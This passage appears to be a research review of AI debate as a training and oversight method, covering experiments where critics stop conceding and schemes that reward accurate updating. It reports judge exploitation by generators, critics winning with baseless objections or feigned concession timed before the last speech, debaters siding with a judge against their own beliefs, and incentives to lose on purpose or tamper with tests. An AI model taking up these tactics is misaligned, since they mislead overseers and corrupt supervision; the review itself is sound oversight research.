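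The critic's own opinion of the solution doesn't change this. Let p be the probability it gives to the solution being correct. Compared with conceding, an objection wins an extra share a of the votes if the solution is correct, and an extra share b if it is wrong. The expected advantage of objecting is

pa + (1 − p)b

With p = 0.95, a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the advantage is 0.0725. A critic that is certain the solution is correct still gains 0.05 by objecting. Conceding would be better for the critic only if the judge tended to turn against solutions the critic endorsed.

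Training acts on these small differences. The model writes several critiques of the same solution and receives a separate reward for each. Some critiques may admit that the solution is right, while others attack it. If the attacks receive slightly higher rewards on average, they become more common.

The generator has no incentive to concede either. In the version of the game with a rebuttal, the judge rules only on the generator's original answer. A generator that admitted a mistake and corrected it would get no reward for the correction and would probably lose whatever votes it still had.

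A debater trained to compete may still concede, depending on how the reward for agreeing compares with the reward for a failed objection. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of Elasky and colleagues' experiments, describes a different payoff that the team hopes to use in training. When the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both get zero, or a penalty if both are wrong. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a critic with a 30% chance of winning would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from objecting, so it does better to agree with a correct solution, which earns 0. But the penalty works only where somebody can tell that both debaters are wrong.

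### A critic that stopped conceding

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their experiments in August 2026. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. The generator solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

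The researchers compared training against the judge alone, training with one critique, and training with a critique and a rebuttal. They also trained one model on the true answers to estimate how well any judge-based method could do. In the other conditions, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. Kenton and colleagues give no counts, but they saw the same behaviour with two very different prompts. The "Honest Broker" prompt asked the critic to confirm correct solutions. The other prompt told it never to suggest that a solution was correct and, if it found no error, to direct the judge to the step most worth checking.

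Late in training, the critic sometimes identified steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, and sometimes complained about ambiguities in the wording of the problem. These complaints rarely won a majority of the votes but occasionally won a few, so making them earned more reward than conceding.

In one debate, about 60% of the way through training, the generator correctly found the values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic said the solution was wrong because of how it handled the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

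An inability to recognize correct solutions probably doesn't explain why the critic stopped conceding. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic against a frozen generator. When they rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which sometimes meant endorsing the solution, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too stubborn. If the judge was stubborn, its entrenchment would have removed much of the reward for an accurate concession.

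In preliminary runs, training with debates that could end in a draw did no better than training against the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues don't explain how they scored a draw, which could matter a great deal. If a draw earned half the reward, it would appeal to a critic facing a correct solution, but also to a generator defending a wrong one.

The reward overrode the generator's instructions too, this time with a better result. Prompted to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, the generator did so at first, but it soon learned in training to ignore the prompt and solve the problems.

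### How a critic that never agrees can help

When Kenton and colleagues trained against the judge alone, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write solutions that the judge accepted whether or not they were correct. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. On problems held back from training, peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap:

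(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

A critic that never concedes can improve training because the generator learns from differences in reward between its own solutions. The critic helps if its objections make wrong solutions lose more votes than right ones do. The table shows this with invented figures for 100 solutions, 60 of them right.

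| Critic | Votes for right solutions | Votes for wrong solutions | Gap | Accuracy of votes | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 63% | 0.17 |
| Always objects, and is most convincing about real errors | 80% | 35% | 45 points | 74% | 0.45 |
| Always objects and usually wins | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 56% | 0.31 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used to track the judge's performance. It is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the bottom row, the judge is less accurate than it would be without a critic, and it votes against correct solutions most of the time, but the generator still has a stronger incentive to be correct than it would without a critic.

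The reasons a critic gives can be evidence even if, like the antagonist in the earlier example, it always objects and the objection itself is no evidence. In another of Kenton and colleagues' debates, the generator looked for the smallest value of an expression by assuming that a certain quantity could reach its lower limit. Though allowed only 100 words, the critic explained why the quantity couldn't reach that limit, and the judge correctly ruled against the solution.

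Kenton and colleagues say the critic doesn't need to be fair, because they keep only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and accept that it may lie. But they found that it fell short of this ideal, mixing real criticisms with shallow, emphatic demands for a favourable verdict.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone, but trained only one model on the true answers, so the 45% figure is imprecise. In debate, they cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. Slower training could by itself have delayed the point at which the generator began to exploit the judge. When they matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, both players seemed to have stopped improving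 by about 40% of the way through training. That makes a delayed decline less likely, but a baseline trained at the same slow pace would be a better check.

### What the benefit depended on

When its critiques had no length limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think judge exploitation is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also restricts honest criticism, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

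The critic also had to keep learning. In preliminary runs, using a frozen critic produced results no better than using the judge alone.

The judge's ability mattered too. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on false claims, and debate did less to keep the verdicts informative. Adding a rebuttal raised the weaker judge's accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached with a single critique, even though the researchers prompted the generator to argue against the critique as hard as it could. A rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge. So a rebuttal can help a weak judge even when neither side will concede anything.

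The tasks also favoured debate, because a judge can test a mathematical objection by working through the problem. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one on subjective questions.

### Three other experiments

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems under similar rules. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, much as in the bottom row of the table. In a version with four speeches, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final speech, when the generator could no longer reply. So a concession partway through a debate may be only a tactic.

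The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems, and the researchers had limited the length of its reasoning. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training. For each of 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair of solution and critique. The researchers imitated a better-trained generator by selecting the highest-scoring of several solutions, and a better-trained critic by selecting the most damaging of several critiques.

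On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of task, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A follow-up comment reported that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped far more than picking the harshest one.

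This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic has to learn alongside the generator. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Arcadia instructed both sides, "You are forbidden from conceding", so its critic was adversarial from the start, whereas Kenton and colleagues' critic became adversarial through training. Selection is also much weaker than training, which can gradually teach a generator to beat a fixed critic.

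One of Arcadia's examples shows that a critic can win the right verdict with a wrong calculation. A program used an incorrect formula for the average length of a random walk. For a walker that starts at the middle of three points in a row and stops after visiting both ends, the formula gives 6 steps. One critic also calculated 6 and dismissed the match as an accident, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the true average is 5 (one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other), so the formula and the critic were both wrong.

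Earlier work on training assigned each debater a side, so no debater could concede the whole question. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to defend answers about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Training the model to win debates made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

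The gain seems to have come from better evidence, since trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Refutation seems to have contributed little, since judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two cases written independently. They were also as accurate after one round of speeches as after two. Training can therefore make debaters more informative without making them better at responding to each other.

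### Whether the habit spreads beyond debate

None of these studies tested whether training to win makes a model less willing to admit mistakes outside debate. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects on sycophancy, persuasion and deception to future work. Arcadia's method can't be used to test this, because selecting outputs leaves the model unchanged. Arnesen and colleagues showed that the debaters that did best with their trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o, but the models were still debating.

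The habit may spread, because the same model writes both the critic's speeches and the solutions. Kenton and colleagues discard the speeches after training, but the model keeps whatever it learned from playing the critic. The researchers also argue that a model rewarded for one kind of misconduct, such as tampering with the tests for its code, may become more willing to cut corners elsewhere. This is their main reason for wanting accurate supervision, but it applies equally to a critic rewarded for false objections.

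However, the prompt clearly identifies the critic's role, so the model may learn to withhold concessions only when it plays that role. Training might even help, if a model that has learned to hold its position in debate becomes less likely to capitulate when a user challenges it without giving an argument.

Researchers could find out how debate training affects concession by testing the same model in ordinary conversation before and after training. They would measure how often it abandons right answers after an empty objection, and how often it corrects wrong ones after a sound refutation. If only the first rate falls, training has made the model steadier, but if both fall, it has made the model harder to correct. They could also ask the model to review correct solutions outside debate and count how many it still argues against.

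## Protocols and training methods that reward accurate updating

Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding because it was never rewarded for conceding. Developers can change the incentives by scoring a debater's stated beliefs as well as its wins, training it on cases where it should yield alongside cases where it should hold firm, or changing the rules so that a debater can lose a point without losing the whole debate. Most of these methods need known answers for training. The rest depend on a judge, or a group of models, being right often enough.

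### Scoring stated probabilities

Suppose a debater gives a false claim an 80% chance of being true, hears a sound refutation and moves to 30%. Its Brier penalty falls from 0.8² = 0.64 to 0.3² = 0.09, an improvement of 0.55. Had the claim been true, the same move would have raised the penalty from 0.04 to 0.49, a loss of 0.45. A debater that privately gives the claim probability q therefore expects to gain

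(1 − q) × 0.55 − q × 0.45 = 0.55 − q

The move raises the debater's expected score whenever q is below 55%, and stating q gives the highest expected score. So the score penalises both a debater that stays at 80% after a good refutation and one that drops to 30% because somebody asked "are you sure?"

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that rewarding a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one should make it overconfident, since shifting more probability to the most likely answer always raises the average reward. The paper also describes a reward that corrects this. The model picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities. If the answer is right, the model earns 1 minus the probability it gave that answer, and if it is wrong, the model loses that probability. An answer picked with 80% probability therefore earns 0.2 or loses 0.8, which average to zero if such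 answers are right 80% of the time. On average, this reward pushes the model in the same direction as minimising the Brier score.

Developers could reward a debater's speeches according to the verdict and separately score its private forecast of that verdict. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between different models, debaters' final bets on themselves averaged 83%. A debater that always bet 83% and won half the time would have a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always betting 50%.

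Scoring the forecast alone would tempt a debater to lose on purpose, because predicting defeat and then losing earns a perfect score. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which deals with the same temptation in ordinary question answering. The model gives an answer and its confidence in it, then earns 1 if the answer is right, minus the Brier penalty on the confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model says so honestly, its average reward is

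p − p(1 − p) = p²

This always rises with p, so giving a deliberately bad answer never helps. The same is true for a debater rewarded for winning instead of being right, as long as the forecast is weighted no more heavily than the win.

Someone still has to determine whether the claim was true. If the judge's verdict is used as the answer, the debater learns to predict the verdict. Suppose a claim is false, but the judge upholds claims like it 70% of the time. A debater that lowers its forecast from 80% to 30% then worsens its expected Brier score by 0.15, and the best forecast is 70%. The debater can also improve its score by persuading the judge to give the verdict it predicted.

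*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a group of responses in place of an answer key. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule in which each member of the group answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the group predicts, on average, that 20% of responses will name Canberra as Australia's capital and 80% will name Sydney, but the actual shares are 40% and 60%. Canberra scores log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 and Sydney scores log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. This works because those who know the answer is Canberra also expect many others to say Sydney, while those who say Sydney expect nearly everyone to agree.

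A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rewards within a group always add up to zero, so its members can't all gain by agreeing on an answer. But the method depends on some members being better informed than others. If every copy of a model shares a misconception, no answer will be surprisingly common. In other cases, the surprisingly common answer can be wrong.

### Forecasting where the judge will end up

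In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposes training one model, the forecaster, to predict the probability a judge will assign to a claim after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes whatever argument would move that prediction furthest in either direction. The two models take turns until the prediction stops changing. The judge then reads the arguments and gives a final probability, and training scores every earlier prediction against it. The adversary's reward is the size of each shift it causes. In Hubinger's analogy, the forecaster sets prices in a market and the adversary trades on them. After training, developers keep the forecaster and discard the adversary.

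Suppose the question is whether a program works, and the forecaster starts at 80%. The adversary presents a failing test, and the forecast drops to 30%. The adversary then shows that the test used an input the program was never meant to accept, and the forecast rises to 75%, which is also the judge's final view. The adversary earns 0.5 for the first change and 0.45 for the second, while the forecaster is penalized for dropping to 30%. With practice, the forecaster should learn to check whether a test is valid before reacting to it, and invalid tests will then earn the adversary nothing.

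Neither model has a side to defend, so neither needs to concede. The forecaster loses if it ignores an argument the judge will accept, or if it gives way to one the judge will end up rejecting. This training requires no answer key, but it depends on the judge's final opinion being good. If the judge accepts a false argument and no reply corrects the error, the forecaster will learn to predict the mistake.

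The adversary must also optimize only for its next move. If it plans ahead, it can earn 0.95 by presenting the failing test and the flaw in it separately, instead of 0.05 by presenting them together. Hubinger suggests using the forecaster to help check that neither model plans ahead, and argues that this check is easier than checking whether a model plans beyond a whole debate.

A commenter on the proposal objects that market making requires more of the judge than debate does. Suppose the judge can only add two numbers at a time, and the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, the debaters can keep halving the list and disputing one half, and in about ten steps they reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the arguments alone have to convince the judge of the total, which would take 1,023 additions.

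In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with a version that involves no training, using five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Each model played both roles, and its own last prediction counted as the answer. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Average changes ranged across question sets from a gain of 6 to 10 points for Qwen3 models, and from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5 for the GPT and Llama families. OpenAI's two open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, became less accurate in eight of their ten tests.

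The study compared later predictions with each model's first one, so more time to think may explain some of the gains, as it may in Lee's experiment. There was also no separate judge for the model to forecast. The results show that arguing with itself can help a model, but they provide little evidence about what training under Hubinger's rules would do.

### Penalising predictable changes of mind

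He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective, and say that if training lowered both that score and the Brier score, this would be new evidence that the measure is useful. *From Drift to Coherence* trains for the same property in a simpler setting. When Llama 3.1 8B answered one multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. They shouldn't have drifted, because the model was receiving no new evidence. Showing the model a few answers from independent runs at the start greatly reduced the drift. Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift also reduced it, without making the model less accurate.

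A debater, however, does receive new arguments, and it can keep a perfect Martingale Score by ignoring them.

A second test used by Akke and colleagues has the same weakness. It compares how far beliefs move with how much certainty they gain. For a Bayesian, the average squared change in a belief b equals the average fall in b(1 − b), which measures uncertainty. For the judge in the earlier example, who moves from 60% to either 30% or 80%, the average squared change is

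0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06

Uncertainty falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.18, and this reduction of 0.06 equals the average movement in belief. If a judge overreacts, its beliefs move more on average than its uncertainty falls. But a judge that never updates also passes this test, because its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero.

A model could also hide entrenchment by blurring its opening statement. Suppose its true slope is +0.05 and its starting beliefs have a variance of 0.05. Adding random errors of about 5 points to the first belief it states, with a variance of 0.0025, changes the measured slope to

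(0.05 × 0.05 − 0.0025) / (0.05 + 0.0025) = 0

A martingale penalty discourages belief changes that can be predicted from the model's starting belief. A model can avoid the penalty by never changing its beliefs, which leaves its reasoning as entrenched as before, so training has to score accuracy too. Where answers are known, the Brier score already penalises every kind of bad updating, so a martingale penalty adds little. The penalty could be more useful on questions that nobody can settle, if developers mix them with questions that have known answers and the model can't learn to freeze its beliefs only on the unsettled ones.

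### Training models to hold and to yield

Training a model to resist pushback can reduce capitulation, but it can also stop the model from accepting corrections. For example, a model that starts out 60% accurate might correct 40% of its wrong answers when challenged and abandon 10% of its right ones. By Lee's rule, a challenge raises its accuracy by 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10, or 10 points. If resistance training halves both rates, the model looks steadier, but a challenge now raises its accuracy by only 5 points.

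In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained models to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion. They generated dialogues in which one model tried to talk another into or out of an answer, then used the answer key to decide whether the second model should have yielded. Training in only one direction made models too stubborn or too easily persuaded. Training in both directions gave the best results on a mixture of good and bad persuasion. If the good and bad persuaders in the training data wrote differently, a model could still learn to respond to their style and ignore what they said.

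Moving a belief by the right amount is a finer skill than yielding at the right times. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The models had to infer a user's preferences from a series of choices between flights. Models trained on an ideal Bayesian's guesses, including early guesses that turned out to be wrong, did better than models trained on the right answers, and the skill carried over to hotels and online shopping. The early guesses probably helped because they show how much to conclude from a little evidence, whereas training on the right answers rewards certainty that the evidence doesn't yet support.

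*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) also uses an exact belief, but as part of a reward. The agent lists the possibilities it still considers open, and a simulator compares the list with what the evidence has actually ruled out. The agent gets the highest reward for listing exactly the possibilities that remain and a large penalty for excluding all of them, which discourages false certainty. The paper addresses agents that state a belief and then act against it, much as Qwen3-32B settled on C and answered D. Both methods need a setting where someone can calculate the correct belief, which nobody can do for a policy motion. He and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make models more Bayesian also tended to need such extra machinery, which limits their practical use.

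*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using only the correct final answer to each mathematics problem. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. The researchers pick two, ideally one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shuffle them and ask the model to consider both and answer again. Each answer, in either round, receives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same problems. For each result, five copies of the model voted on an answer, read one another's solutions once and voted again. The figures are averages over four sets of competition and school mathematics problems.

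| Model and training | First vote | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, discussion added almost nothing, as Choi and colleagues' tally model predicts. Liu and colleagues extend that model by letting each participant add votes from its own critique of what it has read. In the earlier example, a tally of three right answers and two wrong ones gained five more in the same proportion, and the expected share of right answers stayed at 60%. If the participant's critique adds two votes, each with a 90% chance of going to the right answer, the expected share becomes

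(3 + 3 + 1.8) / (5 + 5 + 2) = 0.65

The next round adds less because the same critique is added to a longer tally. The participants also grow more alike as they read the same solutions, which makes voting less useful. In most of the tests, accuracy rose for the first few rounds and then fell.

This method addresses both entrenchment and capitulation, since a model loses reward if it keeps a wrong first answer or abandons a right one. But a model could ignore both solutions, solve the problem again, and earn the same reward if its answer was right. Self-debate training also produced extra responses for each problem, so some of the improvement may come from more practice. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a model trained this way may change its answer when it should and still be overconfident.

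### Stating confidence during a discussion

A participant in a discussion can make better use of another's disagreement if it knows how sure the other is. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. In the paper's system, ConfMAD, each model attached a confidence score to its answer. Without training the models, the researchers used questions with known answers to adjust the scores, so that a 70 from one model would mean roughly the same as a 70 from the other.

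On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama was right 82.0% of the time on its own, 76.7% after an ordinary discussion with GPT-4o mini, and 83.4% after a discussion with adjusted confidence scores. The scores therefore mainly kept discussion from lowering Llama's accuracy. The pair's accuracy was also higher with scores than without them (83.3% versus 78.3%), but some of that gain may come from how the researchers chose the final answer. They took the more confident model's answer when they had scores and settled ties at random when they didn't.

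Raw confidence scores could mislead. When GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 still disagreed after one round of discussion on MMLU, and one of them was right, the right one had the higher raw score in only 27 of 99 cases. With adjusted scores, the figure was 100 of 174. Lin and Hooi fitted the adjustment only to answers from before the discussion, so it can't fully correct for confidence that rises during the discussion. The method also doesn't reward honesty, so a debater could promote its own answer by overstating its confidence.

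Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained the models with a reward for right answers and a logarithmic score for stated confidence. They prove that if confident answers are more often right, and participants weight what they read by confidence, the expected share of right answers rises from round to round. For example, with three right answers at confidence 8 and two wrong ones at confidence 5, the weighted share of right answers is 24/34, or 71%, compared with 60% without weights. The effect reverses if the wrong answers are the confident ones, and swapping the two confidence levels in this example lowers the share to 48%.

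The table shows average accuracy over six tests for five copies of each model. Both trained versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, which made it more likely that at least one answer was right.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without discussion | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Discussion after training for right answers only | 74.0% | 70.0% |
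| Discussion after training for right answers and confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Rewarding confidence added about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama. Four of the six tests also supplied training questions, but accuracy improved on the other two as well.

The logarithmic score brings back the temptation to be wrong on purpose if it carries too much weight. With equal weights on the two rewards, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects

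0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31

A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero would get a reward of almost 0. With these weights, answering wrongly on purpose has a higher expected reward than trying to be right whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. A smaller weight on confidence reduces the problem, and the Brier version in RLCR avoids it.

### Making concessions follow from lost exchanges

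*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, a system for questions without agreed answers that takes part of the decision to concede away from the debater. Each debater keeps a structured record of its thesis, the claims that support it, and the evidence and assumptions behind them, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each. No claim can be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. A debater facing a challenge must refute it, concede or defer. A separate model, the adjudicator, then rules for one side or leaves the matter unresolved.

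A debater that loses an exchange has to weaken at least one part of its case, even if it never admitted the point, so denying a sound objection helps only if the denial convinces the adjudicator. A debater can admit that it has no answer yet without weakening its case, because an unresolved objection goes on its record as an uncertainty.

The system needs no known answers, but its objective is easy to game. Instructions in the prompt encourage each debater to raise the strength of its thesis, which for n claims is

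average claim strength × n / (n + 1)

Two claims of strength 0.8 give the thesis a strength of 0.53. If the debater loses an exchange and has to cut one claim to 0.6, the thesis falls to 0.47. Adding two new claims of strength 0.7 then raises it to 0.56, higher than before the loss. Because the formula rewards a broad case, a debater can offset a concession with new claims until somebody challenges those too.

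Giovannelli and Kent tested CHAL with OpenAI's o4-mini, running ten debates in each setting on whether free will exists. An empiricist did better than a believer in the supernatural when the adjudicator judged by logic, and the result reversed when it judged by duty-based ethics. The debaters clearly responded to the rulings, but it is harder to tell whether they updated accurately. Debates under the same rules on questions with known answers would make that easier to judge.

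### Choosing a side and losing track of who wrote what

A debater that can choose its side doesn't have to argue against the answer it would otherwise give. One of Lin and Hooi's baseline methods did the reverse, making one model oppose whatever the other had answered. It was the least accurate debate method in five of eight comparisons. On difficult arithmetic, GPT-4o mini alone was right 62.8% of the time and Phi-4 alone 76.0%, but together they reached only 59.0% when Phi-4 had to disagree. The model forced to disagree gave wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly.

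Letting debaters choose their side has a different weakness. They are still rewarded for winning, so they may choose the side the judge favors. Kenton and colleagues' open debates in 2024 couldn't show this, because no debater actually chose its side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues let models choose sides on subjective questions. They first recorded what each model believed, then described a judge who held the opposite view. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but their arguments against their beliefs were rated higher in quality in direct comparisons.

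A model that chooses to argue the judge's side gives up its own answer before anyone has challenged it. Developers could prevent this by making debaters choose a side before they learn anything about the judge. Even then, the fact that debaters are more persuasive when sincere helps only if their beliefs are usually true, because they will also argue well for mistakes they sincerely believe.

Developers can also reduce a debater's bias toward its side by hiding which speeches it wrote, or by asking a fresh copy to assess the debate. Neither method requires an answer key or training, but the experiments on Gemma suggest that a fresh copy may be too easily swayed by objections. Developers could reduce the influence of any one speech by showing several copies both sides in full, unlabelled and in varying order, and averaging their estimates.

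Fresh copies of a debater also have no incentive to stay consistent with what earlier copies said. One copy could make a vague claim in the first speech, and a later copy could interpret it in whatever way suits its argument.

### Holding a debater to what it said

Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added to AI debate in 2020, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to anything said since, so it can't tailor its answers to later arguments.

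Suppose Alice says that a program handles all ordinary inputs. Bob shows that it crashes on an empty list, and Alice replies that an empty list isn't an ordinary input. Later she defends another part of the program by saying that empty lists are common. Bob can now question Alice as she was when she made her first speech, before she heard either objection, and ask whether "ordinary inputs" included empty lists. If she says yes, the program doesn't meet her own description, and if she says no, her later defence fails.

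Hubinger adapts this to market making by attaching a saved copy of the adversary to each of its arguments. If a lie moves the forecast from 30% to 80%, the adversary can earn 0.5 on its next turn by questioning the saved copy and exposing the contradiction. Once the forecaster predicts that lies will be exposed, it stops changing its forecast in response to them, and the adversary earns nothing by lying. The method works without known answers, but the judge has to recognise a contradiction. A lie can still go undetected if the adversary's story is consistent or if nobody asks the right question.

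Capitulation could make cross-examination unfair to an honest debater. If Bob keeps asking "are you sure?", the saved copy may change a true answer and create a contradiction. Since copies are easy to make, the rules could give Bob a new copy for every question, ban follow-ups that only express doubt, and count an answer only if most copies give it. Gemma's tendency to stick to its own visible answer would then be useful, because the copy should stand by what it meant when it spoke.

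Cross-examination shows what a claim meant when the debater made it, but the rules can still let the debater withdraw the claim openly. When Bob shows that the program crashes, Alice can admit that her description was wrong and lower her stated probability that the program works from 80% to 30%. If the program is faulty, this reduces her Brier penalty by 0.55. The rules would penalise her only for maintaining that empty lists both are and aren't ordinary inputs. A protocol can therefore require debaters to be consistent about the claims they have made while leaving everyone, including the judge, free to revise the verdict.
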